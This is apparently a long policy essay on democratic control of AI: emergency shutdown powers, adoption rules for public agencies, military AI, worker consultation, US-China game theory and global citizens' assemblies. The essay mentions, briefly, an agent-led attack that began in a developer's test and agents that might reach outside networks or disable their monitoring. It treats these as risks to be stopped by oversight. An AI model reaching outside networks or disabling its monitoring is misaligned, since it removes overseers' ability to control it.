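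Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Anthropic's bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. This threshold would prevent a shutdown over a minor fault, but officials would have to estimate deaths in advance, and a company could dispute any estimate.

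They would also have to decide how likely the harm must be. Suppose Alder might cause $1 billion in damage, and a shutdown would prevent half of it but cost Alder's users $100 million. On these figures alone, the shutdown is worthwhile if:

chance of the harm × $500 million > $100 million

chance of the harm > 20%

Officials who waited for certainty would usually act too late. But if they acted whenever the chance of harm was just above 20%, nearly four in five shutdown orders would prove unnecessary. Legislators can set a higher threshold to protect users from false alarms, or a lower one if the harm would include deaths, which money can't undo.

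### What a shutdown would switch off

Developers and cloud companies can cut off customers' access to most frontier models, as Anthropic did for two of its own in June 2026, but internal copies may keep running. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so cutting off ChatGPT's customers wouldn't have stopped it. A shutdown order should therefore specify whether it covers public access, internal use, further training or all three.

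Nobody can recall a model's weights after a developer publishes them or someone steals them. Officials could make websites remove Alder's files, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model, but people who already had a copy could still use it on their own machines.

A shutdown also affects people who had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose the benefits offices receive 5,000 claims a day and can process 6,000 with Alder but only 2,000 without it. After a ten-day shutdown:

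backlog = (5,000 − 2,000) × 10 = 30,000 claims

time to clear it = 30,000 ÷ (6,000 − 5,000) = 30 days

Some claimants would still be waiting a month after Alder came back. The offices could reduce the delay by keeping more trained staff or arranging a second model, but both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

Bureau of AI recommends that organisations find out who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else stops working, then rehearse the procedure. This is good advice for officials too. A rehearsal might show that Alder also runs a hospital's appointment system. A shutdown order could then exempt that use or give the hospital a few hours to switch to paper.

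### Is democracy too slow?

Sceptics of democratic oversight argue that AI incidents unfold faster than legislatures can respond, and Congress's record in 2026 gives them some support. The Kill Switch Act appeared within days of OpenAI's announcement, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance to pass AI legislation before the midterm elections had almost gone. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were still discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, an issue that had already divided Congress.

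Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by collecting evidence for later laws, but its narrow definition of a critical safety incident could keep much of the relevant evidence from officials.

A legislature can decide before an emergency who may act, on what evidence and for how long, so that it doesn't have to vote during one. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash. Congress had long before given the agency the power to ground dangerous aircraft, and engineers and officials judged whether this one was dangerous.

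Three days would be too long for some AI incidents. An agent copying 50 files a second could take 10,000 in 200 seconds, before an official had read the first warning. Only an automatic safeguard could stop it in time. American stock exchanges already stop trading automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% before mid-afternoon, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Regulators approved these thresholds in advance, so nobody has to debate them while prices are falling. A law could similarly require an agent to stop if it reached an outside network during a test or tried to disable its monitoring.

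The Medicare breach also suggests that late reporting can be a bigger problem than slow government. Australian officials couldn't respond for at least 63 days because they didn't know about the incident. A duty to tell them promptly would have gained more time than a faster legislature.

### Limits on emergency power

The opposite fear is that officials will use a shutdown power too readily, or against companies they dislike. The Trump administration's conduct towards Anthropic in 2026 makes this fear realistic. The president can fire both the Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary of Homeland Security, so moving the power from one department to the other would do little to protect a company that had angered the president.

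An emergency shutdown power is harder to misuse if the law defines in advance when it applies and a judge can check that those conditions were met. A standard such as "serious and immediate danger" leaves officials wide discretion. A better rule might require them to provide written evidence that a model had escaped its controls or given substantial help with a weapon, and to explain why a narrower order wouldn't work. No list can anticipate every danger, so legislators would probably need to allow some discretion for unfamiliar cases, but they could make those orders expire sooner.

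Time limits work best when an order ends automatically. Under the proposed California ballot initiative, an emergency order would end after 14 days if no hearing has been held. Under the federal National Emergencies Act, by contrast, the president can renew an emergency every year without asking Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than 45 years. To end an emergency that the president supports, Congress usually needs enough votes to override a veto.

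Prompt court review would protect a developer better than a hearing before the agency that issued the shutdown order. Officials could switch Alder off at once but would have to justify the order to a judge within, say, three days. The judge could read secret evidence in private and decide whether the shutdown should continue. Federal courts already handle urgent requests and can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, though the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A judge may not understand the technical evidence and might defer to the government, so the court should be able to appoint its own expert.

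Compensation is harder to get right. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it orders them to kill during a bird flu outbreak, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so farmers have a reason to report an outbreak early. Paying AI developers the same way might encourage them to report incidents, but taxpayers could end up paying for a danger that a rich company created. Officials might also hesitate to act if a mistaken order would cost their department hundreds of millions of dollars.

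It would be fairer to compensate a developer only if a court found that officials had no reasonable grounds for the order. The government would then owe nothing for a reasonable order that turned out to be unnecessary. Claimants and other users need help whether or not the order was lawful, because they suffer the same delay. Developers could pay into a fund for emergency staff at the benefits office, so that people received their money while Alder was off.

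The government should also tell legislators about a shutdown order quickly, perhaps within 48 hours, and put any secret evidence in a confidential annex. Legislators could question the officials in private and refuse to renew the power if an administration had abused it. The public account could follow once the developer had fixed the fault. It should give the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report, the reasons for the order, and the harm the shutdown caused. Voters could then see whether the company had hidden the problem, the government had overreacted, or both had acted reasonably on the evidence they had at the time.

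## Control over where AI is adopted

An emergency order could cut off all of a model's customers at once, but far more often an organisation has to decide whether to use the model for one particular job. A regulator's approval of Alder would not settle that question, because a system can do well in tests and badly in practice. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

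An AI system can work well and still be unsuitable for a particular use. A benefits office has to ask whether claimants could challenge a refusal, and an army has to ask whether a commander would still be accountable for a strike. If an employer used an AI system to time its staff's breaks, the staff might object more if the system became more accurate.

### One office, from need to withdrawal

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the rules keep much of the Biden administration's system. They merge that system's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into a single "high-impact" category. The rules don't bind the state benefits office that is considering Alder, but suppose its state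 has copied them.

The office first has to show that it needs Alder. Suppose disability claims take 60 days, 40 of which the office spends waiting for hospitals to send medical records. Even if Alder read every file instantly, it could save at most 20 days. A few clerks who called the hospitals to request overdue records might save more.

OMB requires this kind of comparison in an *impact assessment*, which an agency must complete before it puts a high-impact system into use. The assessment also covers data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The signature lets an inspector or legislator later find out who made the decision. The review is a weaker check, since the reviewer works for the same agency and may not want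 to block a project that the agency's head has announced.

Much of the office's control then depends on its contract with the developer. OMB recommends that agencies keep the rights to their data, bar suppliers from training commercial products on it without permission, and avoid terms that make it hard to change suppliers. The office would also want the contract to cover security and require notice before the developer replaces Alder with a newer version, because an assessment of one version may not hold for the next.

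A single state office may have little bargaining power, so a standard clause can help. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, issued one for AI around the start of October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. OMB sets no maximum scale or duration, so a pilot could run for a long time without a full assessment.

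A small trial can also miss a serious fault. If 2% of claimants have a disability that Alder often misjudges, a trial with 1,000 claims would include about 20 of their claims. If Alder's error rate for this group were 10% instead of 5%, it would make about two mistakes instead of one, and nobody would notice the difference. With 1,000 claims from that group alone, the office would see about 100 mistakes instead of 50.

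Once Alder is in use, the office lists it in a public inventory, which federal agencies must update at least once a year. Claimants can learn from the inventory that the office uses AI, but not whether Alder affected their own claims.

Claimants must also get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Appeals correct only the errors that people contest. If Alder wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 100 claimants appeal and 80 win, the other 920 still go without money they are owed. In Michigan, software decided fraud cases for the unemployment agency from 2013 to 2015, and a later state review of about 22,000 of those decisions found that 93% were wrong. To find such errors sooner, the benefits office could recheck a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed.

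If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI for it. But the chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An office that had dismissed its claims staff could honestly cite the second ground against almost any requirement that meant switching Alder off. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and generally publish a summary of its reasons.

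### Which uses count, and who checks them

All these duties apply only to high-impact uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used this way for benefits decisions is high-impact, but an official can document why a particular use isn't. The benefits office could argue that Alder only sorts claims and that clerks decide them. This argument would be convincing if the clerks often disagreed with Alder, but not if they accepted 99% of its suggestions.

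The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has taken a similar view of recruitment. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening. But in August 2026 the office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision, but a rejected applicant can't easily find out whether anyone did.

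Human review also takes staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture gave that description of the practice in October. Suppose the state receives 5,000 benefits claims a day and a clerk needs ten minutes to check each one:

5,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 833 hours ≈ 119 clerks working seven hours each

With only 40 clerks, each claim would get just over three minutes. The state could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed every claim.

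### The European duties and their postponement

The EU AI Act places duties on organisations that use certain AI systems as well as on the companies that build them. The high-risk uses it lists include decisions about public benefits, hiring, education, credit and policing. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the listed systems. *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, says the duty also covers organisations that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance, but does not cover AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

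Under the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, a European benefits office would have to describe how it planned to use Alder, how often and for how long, which people this would probably affect and what harm they might suffer. It would also have to describe how people would oversee the system and what the office would do if something went wrong, including how it would handle complaints.

The office would send the results to a national regulator, and a summary would go into an EU database. Article 27 doesn't require the office to wait for the regulator's approval, or to give up Alder if the assessment finds a serious risk. The article's effect therefore depends on whether the regulator, journalists or claimants act on what they read.

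None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

EU legislators justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. This argument is reasonable where suppliers are concerned, because they can't easily build a system to a standard that doesn't exist. It is less convincing for the rights assessment, because a benefits office doesn't need a technical standard to describe whom Alder will affect and how those people can complain.

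The rules allow even more time for older systems. If a public authority started using Alder in November 2027 and nobody significantly changed its design, the authority would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Starting a month before the deadline could therefore give it an extra 32 months.

### Do assessments and registers change decisions?

Many organisations haven't done the paperwork. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration found that the agency needed an AI governance board and a better way to classify high-impact uses. OMB's deadline for such boards had passed more than a year earlier.

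In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 70 Dutch government organisations were using or considering 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these appeared in the national algorithm register, though registration was not yet legally required. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. The British government made its register mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but by January 2025 it contained only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

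New York City requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. Employers can also decide that a tool influences their choices too little for the requirement to apply, much as an American agency can decide that a use of AI isn't high-impact.

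An assessment can change a decision about adopting AI, as it did in Amsterdam. The city developed a system called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed its history in 2025. A council that represents welfare recipients opposed the project. City staff found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants too often, and they adjusted it. In a live trial in 2023, the adjusted system wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation, so the city abandoned it.

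The trial on real applications revealed faults that the earlier work had missed, and officials were willing to lose the money they had spent. Had they relied on a written assessment alone, they might have approved the adjusted version. But one case can't show how often this happens, and cities have little reason to publicise a project they dropped quietly.

Outside auditors could find out more, but only if agencies cooperate. The Government Accountability Office spent 18 months examining how the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, handled public data. Four agencies gave it incomplete information and two didn't engage with it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). An audit of agencies' AI assessments could meet the same resistance, although this one wasn't about AI.

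### Military and intelligence use

AI adoption is least visible to the public in the military. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

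Memorandum 11 also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The military has a good reason for these rules, since a supplier that could switch Alder off during a battle would have power over the outcome. But the developer's ability to cut off access is also a safeguard against a dangerous model, and without it only the government could stop the military's copy.

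Under the memorandum, AI must be reliable and controllable, its use must respect civil liberties, and commanders remain accountable. EPIC, a privacy group, calls the promises about rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism has some force, because the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court and leaves many details to later policies and a classified annex.

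One of those policies concerns autonomous weapons. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War until early September to update the department's directive on them, with yearly reviews after that. The 2023 version required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person has to approve every strike.

Memorandum 11 doesn't require anyone to report to Congress. An agency can keep working for up to a year at a time with a company whose contract it should have ended, but it reports the exception only to two White House advisers. But defence laws from 2023 and 2024 require the defence department to tell the defence committees about changes to the autonomous weapons directive within 30 days, and to report regularly through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could also oversee the industry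 partnerships that the memorandum orders.

Congress may have to insist on seeing the classified annex. In Trump's first term, the White House withheld a memorandum on military cyber operations until after a 2019 law required it to give Congress access. A similar law could cover the annex and the list of exceptions.

| | OMB's M-25-21 | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
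| Covers | Most federal agencies | Public and private users, except for military and national security purposes | Military, intelligence and other national security work |
| Assessment before use | High-impact uses | Mostly public services, credit and some insurance | Left to later policy |
| Public register | Yearly inventory, without the Defense Department or intelligence agencies | EU database, partly closed to the public | None required |
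| Timing | Minimum practices due by April 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | In effect since June 2026 |

### What workers can decide

Employees have a stake in AI at work and are often the first to notice when it fails. The EU AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. This duty now begins in December 2027, and it does not let workers veto the system.

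German *works councils*, which employees elect, have more power. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. If the two can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can also bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. But its veto doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company didn't need the council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company couldn't see what they did there.

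American workers mostly depend on what their union can negotiate, and only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to one. The union at the news organisation Politico won a contract that required 60 days' notice and a chance to bargain before the company introduced AI that would substantially affect members' jobs. The contract also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and launched a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract in both cases.

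The ruling shows that a union can enforce a specific promise about AI. But it came more than a year after the first summaries appeared, so a contract might work better if it barred the employer from using a disputed tool until an arbitrator ruled on it.

Workers' interests can differ from the public's. Caseworkers at the benefits office might oppose Alder because it threatens their jobs, even if it would get claimants their money sooner. They might also warn that it misreads medical files, which claimants would want to know. The office should therefore consult each group separately, as Amsterdam did when it asked welfare recipients about Smart Check.

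### How fast institutions will change

This consultation takes time, and people disagree about how much time there is. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but argues that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of medicines, but clinical trials still take years.

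They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If they are right, legislators have more time than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest, and can use it to improve how hospitals and agencies decide what to adopt.

The main reply is that competition can force organisations to adopt AI before they are ready. Suppose two insurers each spend $40 to process a claim, and one cuts this to $10 by using Alder. The other may have to do the same or lose customers, even if it hasn't finished checking whether Alder treats people fairly. Memorandum 11 applies similar reasoning to countries, citing competitors' use of military AI as a reason to move quickly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills,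 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

This pressure varies widely between institutions. The benefits office can't lose claimants to a rival, so its pressure comes mostly from its budget. Legislators control that budget and could pay for enough clerks to make human review meaningful. A rule that binds every insurer would protect the careful ones from being undercut. Armies are the hardest case because no legislature can bind a foreign army.

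### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how far people should let AI make decisions for them. Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, that some employees there share the view that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to do so could be irrational or even unethical.

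Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also spoken in favor of people's agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had advocated human control of AI in many public remarks and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

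Amodei responded on 25 November, the day the report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei objected that the report blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supported more automation of some tasks but said others might need limits, especially the use of AI to build its successors.

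Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his previous remarks.

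The stated positions are closer than they seem from the argument. Amodei and Altman both reject handing society over to AI, while their companies sell systems that do more and more work without people. Amodei's distinction is easier to apply to a car than to a public agency. If Alder handles a claim from start to finish and refuses it, it has completed a task, but the state has also used its power over a citizen. People still govern in a meaningful sense if legislators wrote the rule that Alder applied and the claimant can get an official to reverse the result.

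They could lose that control gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand the systems that run finance and politics. After ten years with Alder, the benefits office might have no staff left who could judge a claim without it. The office could reduce this risk by having clerks decide a random one in twenty claims before they see Alder's answer. The clerks would keep their skills, and the office would learn how often their decisions differed from Alder's.

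## Decisions that cross national borders

People who claim benefits can at least vote for the legislators who control how the benefits office uses Alder. If a criminal uses Alder to empty a Kenyan shopkeeper's bank account, the shopkeeper has no vote in the country where Alder's developer is based. American and Chinese companies train most frontier models, so the governments of those two countries hold most of the legal power over decisions that could affect everyone.

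Two events in June 2026 showed how little say other countries have. Australia's government did not learn of OpenAI's Medicare breach until September. The American export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, including those who can't vote in American elections.

Other governments have some power. The EU can keep a model off the European market, and any country can decide what its public agencies buy. But neither power stops a company from using a dangerous model internally in California, and published weights can cross a border in minutes. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that power over AI is global while regulation is national and mostly responds to harm after it happens. That seems too pessimistic about the United States and China, whose laws could reach most frontier developers,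 but it describes the position of other countries quite well.

### A stag hunt between rivals

A government that would prefer slower development might not slow down alone. In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compared the problem to a *stag hunt*, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can bring down a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the rest go hungry. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first.

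In this stag hunt, the stag is a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one country or company can gain by racing. Landemore and Tang see two such hunts, one inside the other, with American companies racing each other while the United States races China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

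Invented numbers can illustrate how much trust a country needs before it slows down. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the United States, and China faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that China will pace, the average results are:

pacing = 4p

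racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

If *p* is the chance that the other country also paces, pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* must be more than two-thirds. An American president who put the chance that China would pace at 60% would expect 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, and would race. If China's leaders reasoned the same way, both countries would get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if they both paced.

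Inspections can help here even if they never stop anyone from cheating. Suppose that if China raced, inspections would reveal it early enough for the United States to catch up, raising the value of pacing alone from 0 to 1. Pacing would then be the better choice at any *p* above one-half.

Pacing in a larger group requires more trust in each rival. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to pace, the chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds threshold for pacing, so if a single racer is enough to make pacing fail, the company would race even though it is fairly confident in each rival.

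Pacing need not apply to all AI. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang told a Japanese television programme that translation and other uses known to be safe should keep speeding up, and that they should get the computing power meant for poorly understood systems.

### If racing alone pays best

The argument depends on both countries preferring joint restraint to a lead of their own, and President Trump has suggested that he doesn't, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

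Suppose racing while the other side paces is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then yields 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever *p* is. Each country would race even if it were certain the other would pace, so trust alone can't solve the problem. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

A penalty could make racing alone worse than joint pacing. If a country that raced alone had an 80% chance of getting caught and would then lose 2 points, its average loss would be 1.6. The value of racing alone would fall from 5 to 3.4, below the 4 from joint pacing. The countries would be back in a stag hunt, where each does best by pacing if the other does too. No court can impose such a penalty on the United States or China, so it would have to come from other countries' trade policies or from the rival's response.

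The prospect of a rival's response may be enough to sustain a pacing agreement if the countries face the choice every year. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1 extra point in the first year, then loses 2 points in each later year because the other side races too. A patient government would keep the agreement unless it expected the first year's lead to be permanent. Much of the disagreement over pacing is therefore about whether a lead of a few months in AI could become decisive. Nobody knows whether it could, but a government that believes so will act on that belief whether or not it is true.

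Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, argues that companies switched to refrigerants that spared the ozone layer only after the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, set a date for ending the old ones. The treaty also restricted trade in the old chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so the penalty for refusing to join helped, as did the assurance of a set date.

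Voters may value the outcomes differently from their leaders. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded their questions differently, and none of these figures measures how many people would accept a slowdown if China kept going.

### A global assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang think the way out of a stag hunt is to assure each side that the others will cooperate. This requires inspection of what each side does and a witness that every side believes, but not a world government. Evaluators chosen by American companies would not reassure Beijing, so Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

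Organisers could select the members the way the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis did. It drew 100 locations around the world by a lottery weighted by population. Local organisations then recruited several candidates near each location, and a second lottery chose the members. If an AI assembly allocated 1,000 seats by population, about 170 members would come from China and about 40 from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but the US government might not accept the result as neutral. The organisers could give each country's members a separate vote on whether the evidence was good enough, so that neither the US nor the Chinese government could say the other's citizens had outvoted its own.

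To keep the assembly independent, several countries and foundations could pay into a fund in advance, and a separate body could choose the speakers.

Suppose the American and Chinese governments promise that every developer will wait 60 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Inspectors would examine computing records at sites in both countries. The members would question the inspectors and each government's experts, then publish a finding on whether each side had kept its promise, broken it, or refused the access needed to tell. A refusal would give the other side an early warning.

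This job doesn't suit ordinary citizens perfectly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends assemblies for judgements about values and acceptable risk, but a dispute over computing records is closer to a technical diagnosis. Assembly members could still judge whether inspectors had been free to look where they wanted and whether experts from rival countries agreed. If the experts disagreed about the records, the assembly could do little more than report the disagreement.

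### An earlier plan with a wider question

Landemore's August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, instead proposes a way for people to decide what they want AI to do and what it should never do. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft "global constitution" within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene that last stage so that the companies that started the process don't end up controlling it.

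The first stage is technically plausible, since Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week in 2025. But chatbot users are not a representative sample of the world's population, and the companies would be running a consultation on their own limits. Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this exclusion. That comparison is less reassuring because the correction often took more than a century.

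Cheaper designs include local dialogues that share a common framework and an expert body that pays existing assemblies to take up AI questions, both described in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). A climate assembly, for example, could examine AI's environmental effects. Patel and Wilson reported that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in New York in 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026.

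### Who would listen to it?

A global assembly would be unelected, and most people would never have heard of its members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more generally to scholars' attention to panels chosen by lottery. It favours studying lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour instead. But an assembly that only reports what it has found needs less authority than a legislature. The objection is much stronger against a global constitution, which would set rules for how AI should behave everywhere.

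Members would also need to understand each other. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, points to ten European panels in which about 2,000 randomly selected people deliberated across national borders. Those panels used the EU's professional interpreters, and a global assembly would need many more languages. AI translation could fill the gap but might introduce bias. Landemore cites *The Economist*'s investigation of 25 frontier models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in a long-running survey of 88 countries. Human interpreters could check a sample of the translations, particularly where a single word, such as "pace" or "pause", would change what members had agreed to.

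Authoritarian governments pose a harder problem. Chinese members of the assembly might fear punishment for criticising Beijing, or officials might interfere with the lottery. Secret ballots and anonymity would protect members to some extent, but they wouldn't help if China refused to let its citizens take part. Replacing those citizens with Chinese people who live abroad would hardly convince Beijing. China could also keep the inspectors out of its laboratories, and the assembly then couldn't observe the work done there.

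An assembly couldn't punish a country that broke its promise either. In a true stag hunt this matters less, since a country that trusts the others has no reason to cheat. Landemore expects the global constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She concedes that many governments violate the Declaration daily. Such a document also takes decades to gain influence, as she acknowledges, and AI developers may need restraint much sooner. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. But American companies design most of the best AI chips, so this threat would be weakest against the United States, one of the two countries that matter most.

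### What international talks have produced

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence. They are not allowed to prescribe policies in it. The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

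The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, though companies, researchers and campaign groups can also join. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. Its main formal product is a non-binding summary by the governments that chair it. The Dialogue deals only with non-military AI, so it cannot take up some of the most dangerous competition between the United States and China.

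About 30 organisations support the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect such meetings to citizens' deliberations. In its report, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign asks leaders to create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider the citizens' conclusions. The first could be in the Global Dialogue and at an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. After the July meeting the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit that any community could use. Governments could still reject what they heard at a docking point, but a duty to reply in writing would at least make a rejection visible.

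After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, confirmed a channel for AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if an Alder agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government might use the channel within an hour or decide that it had no reason to use it.

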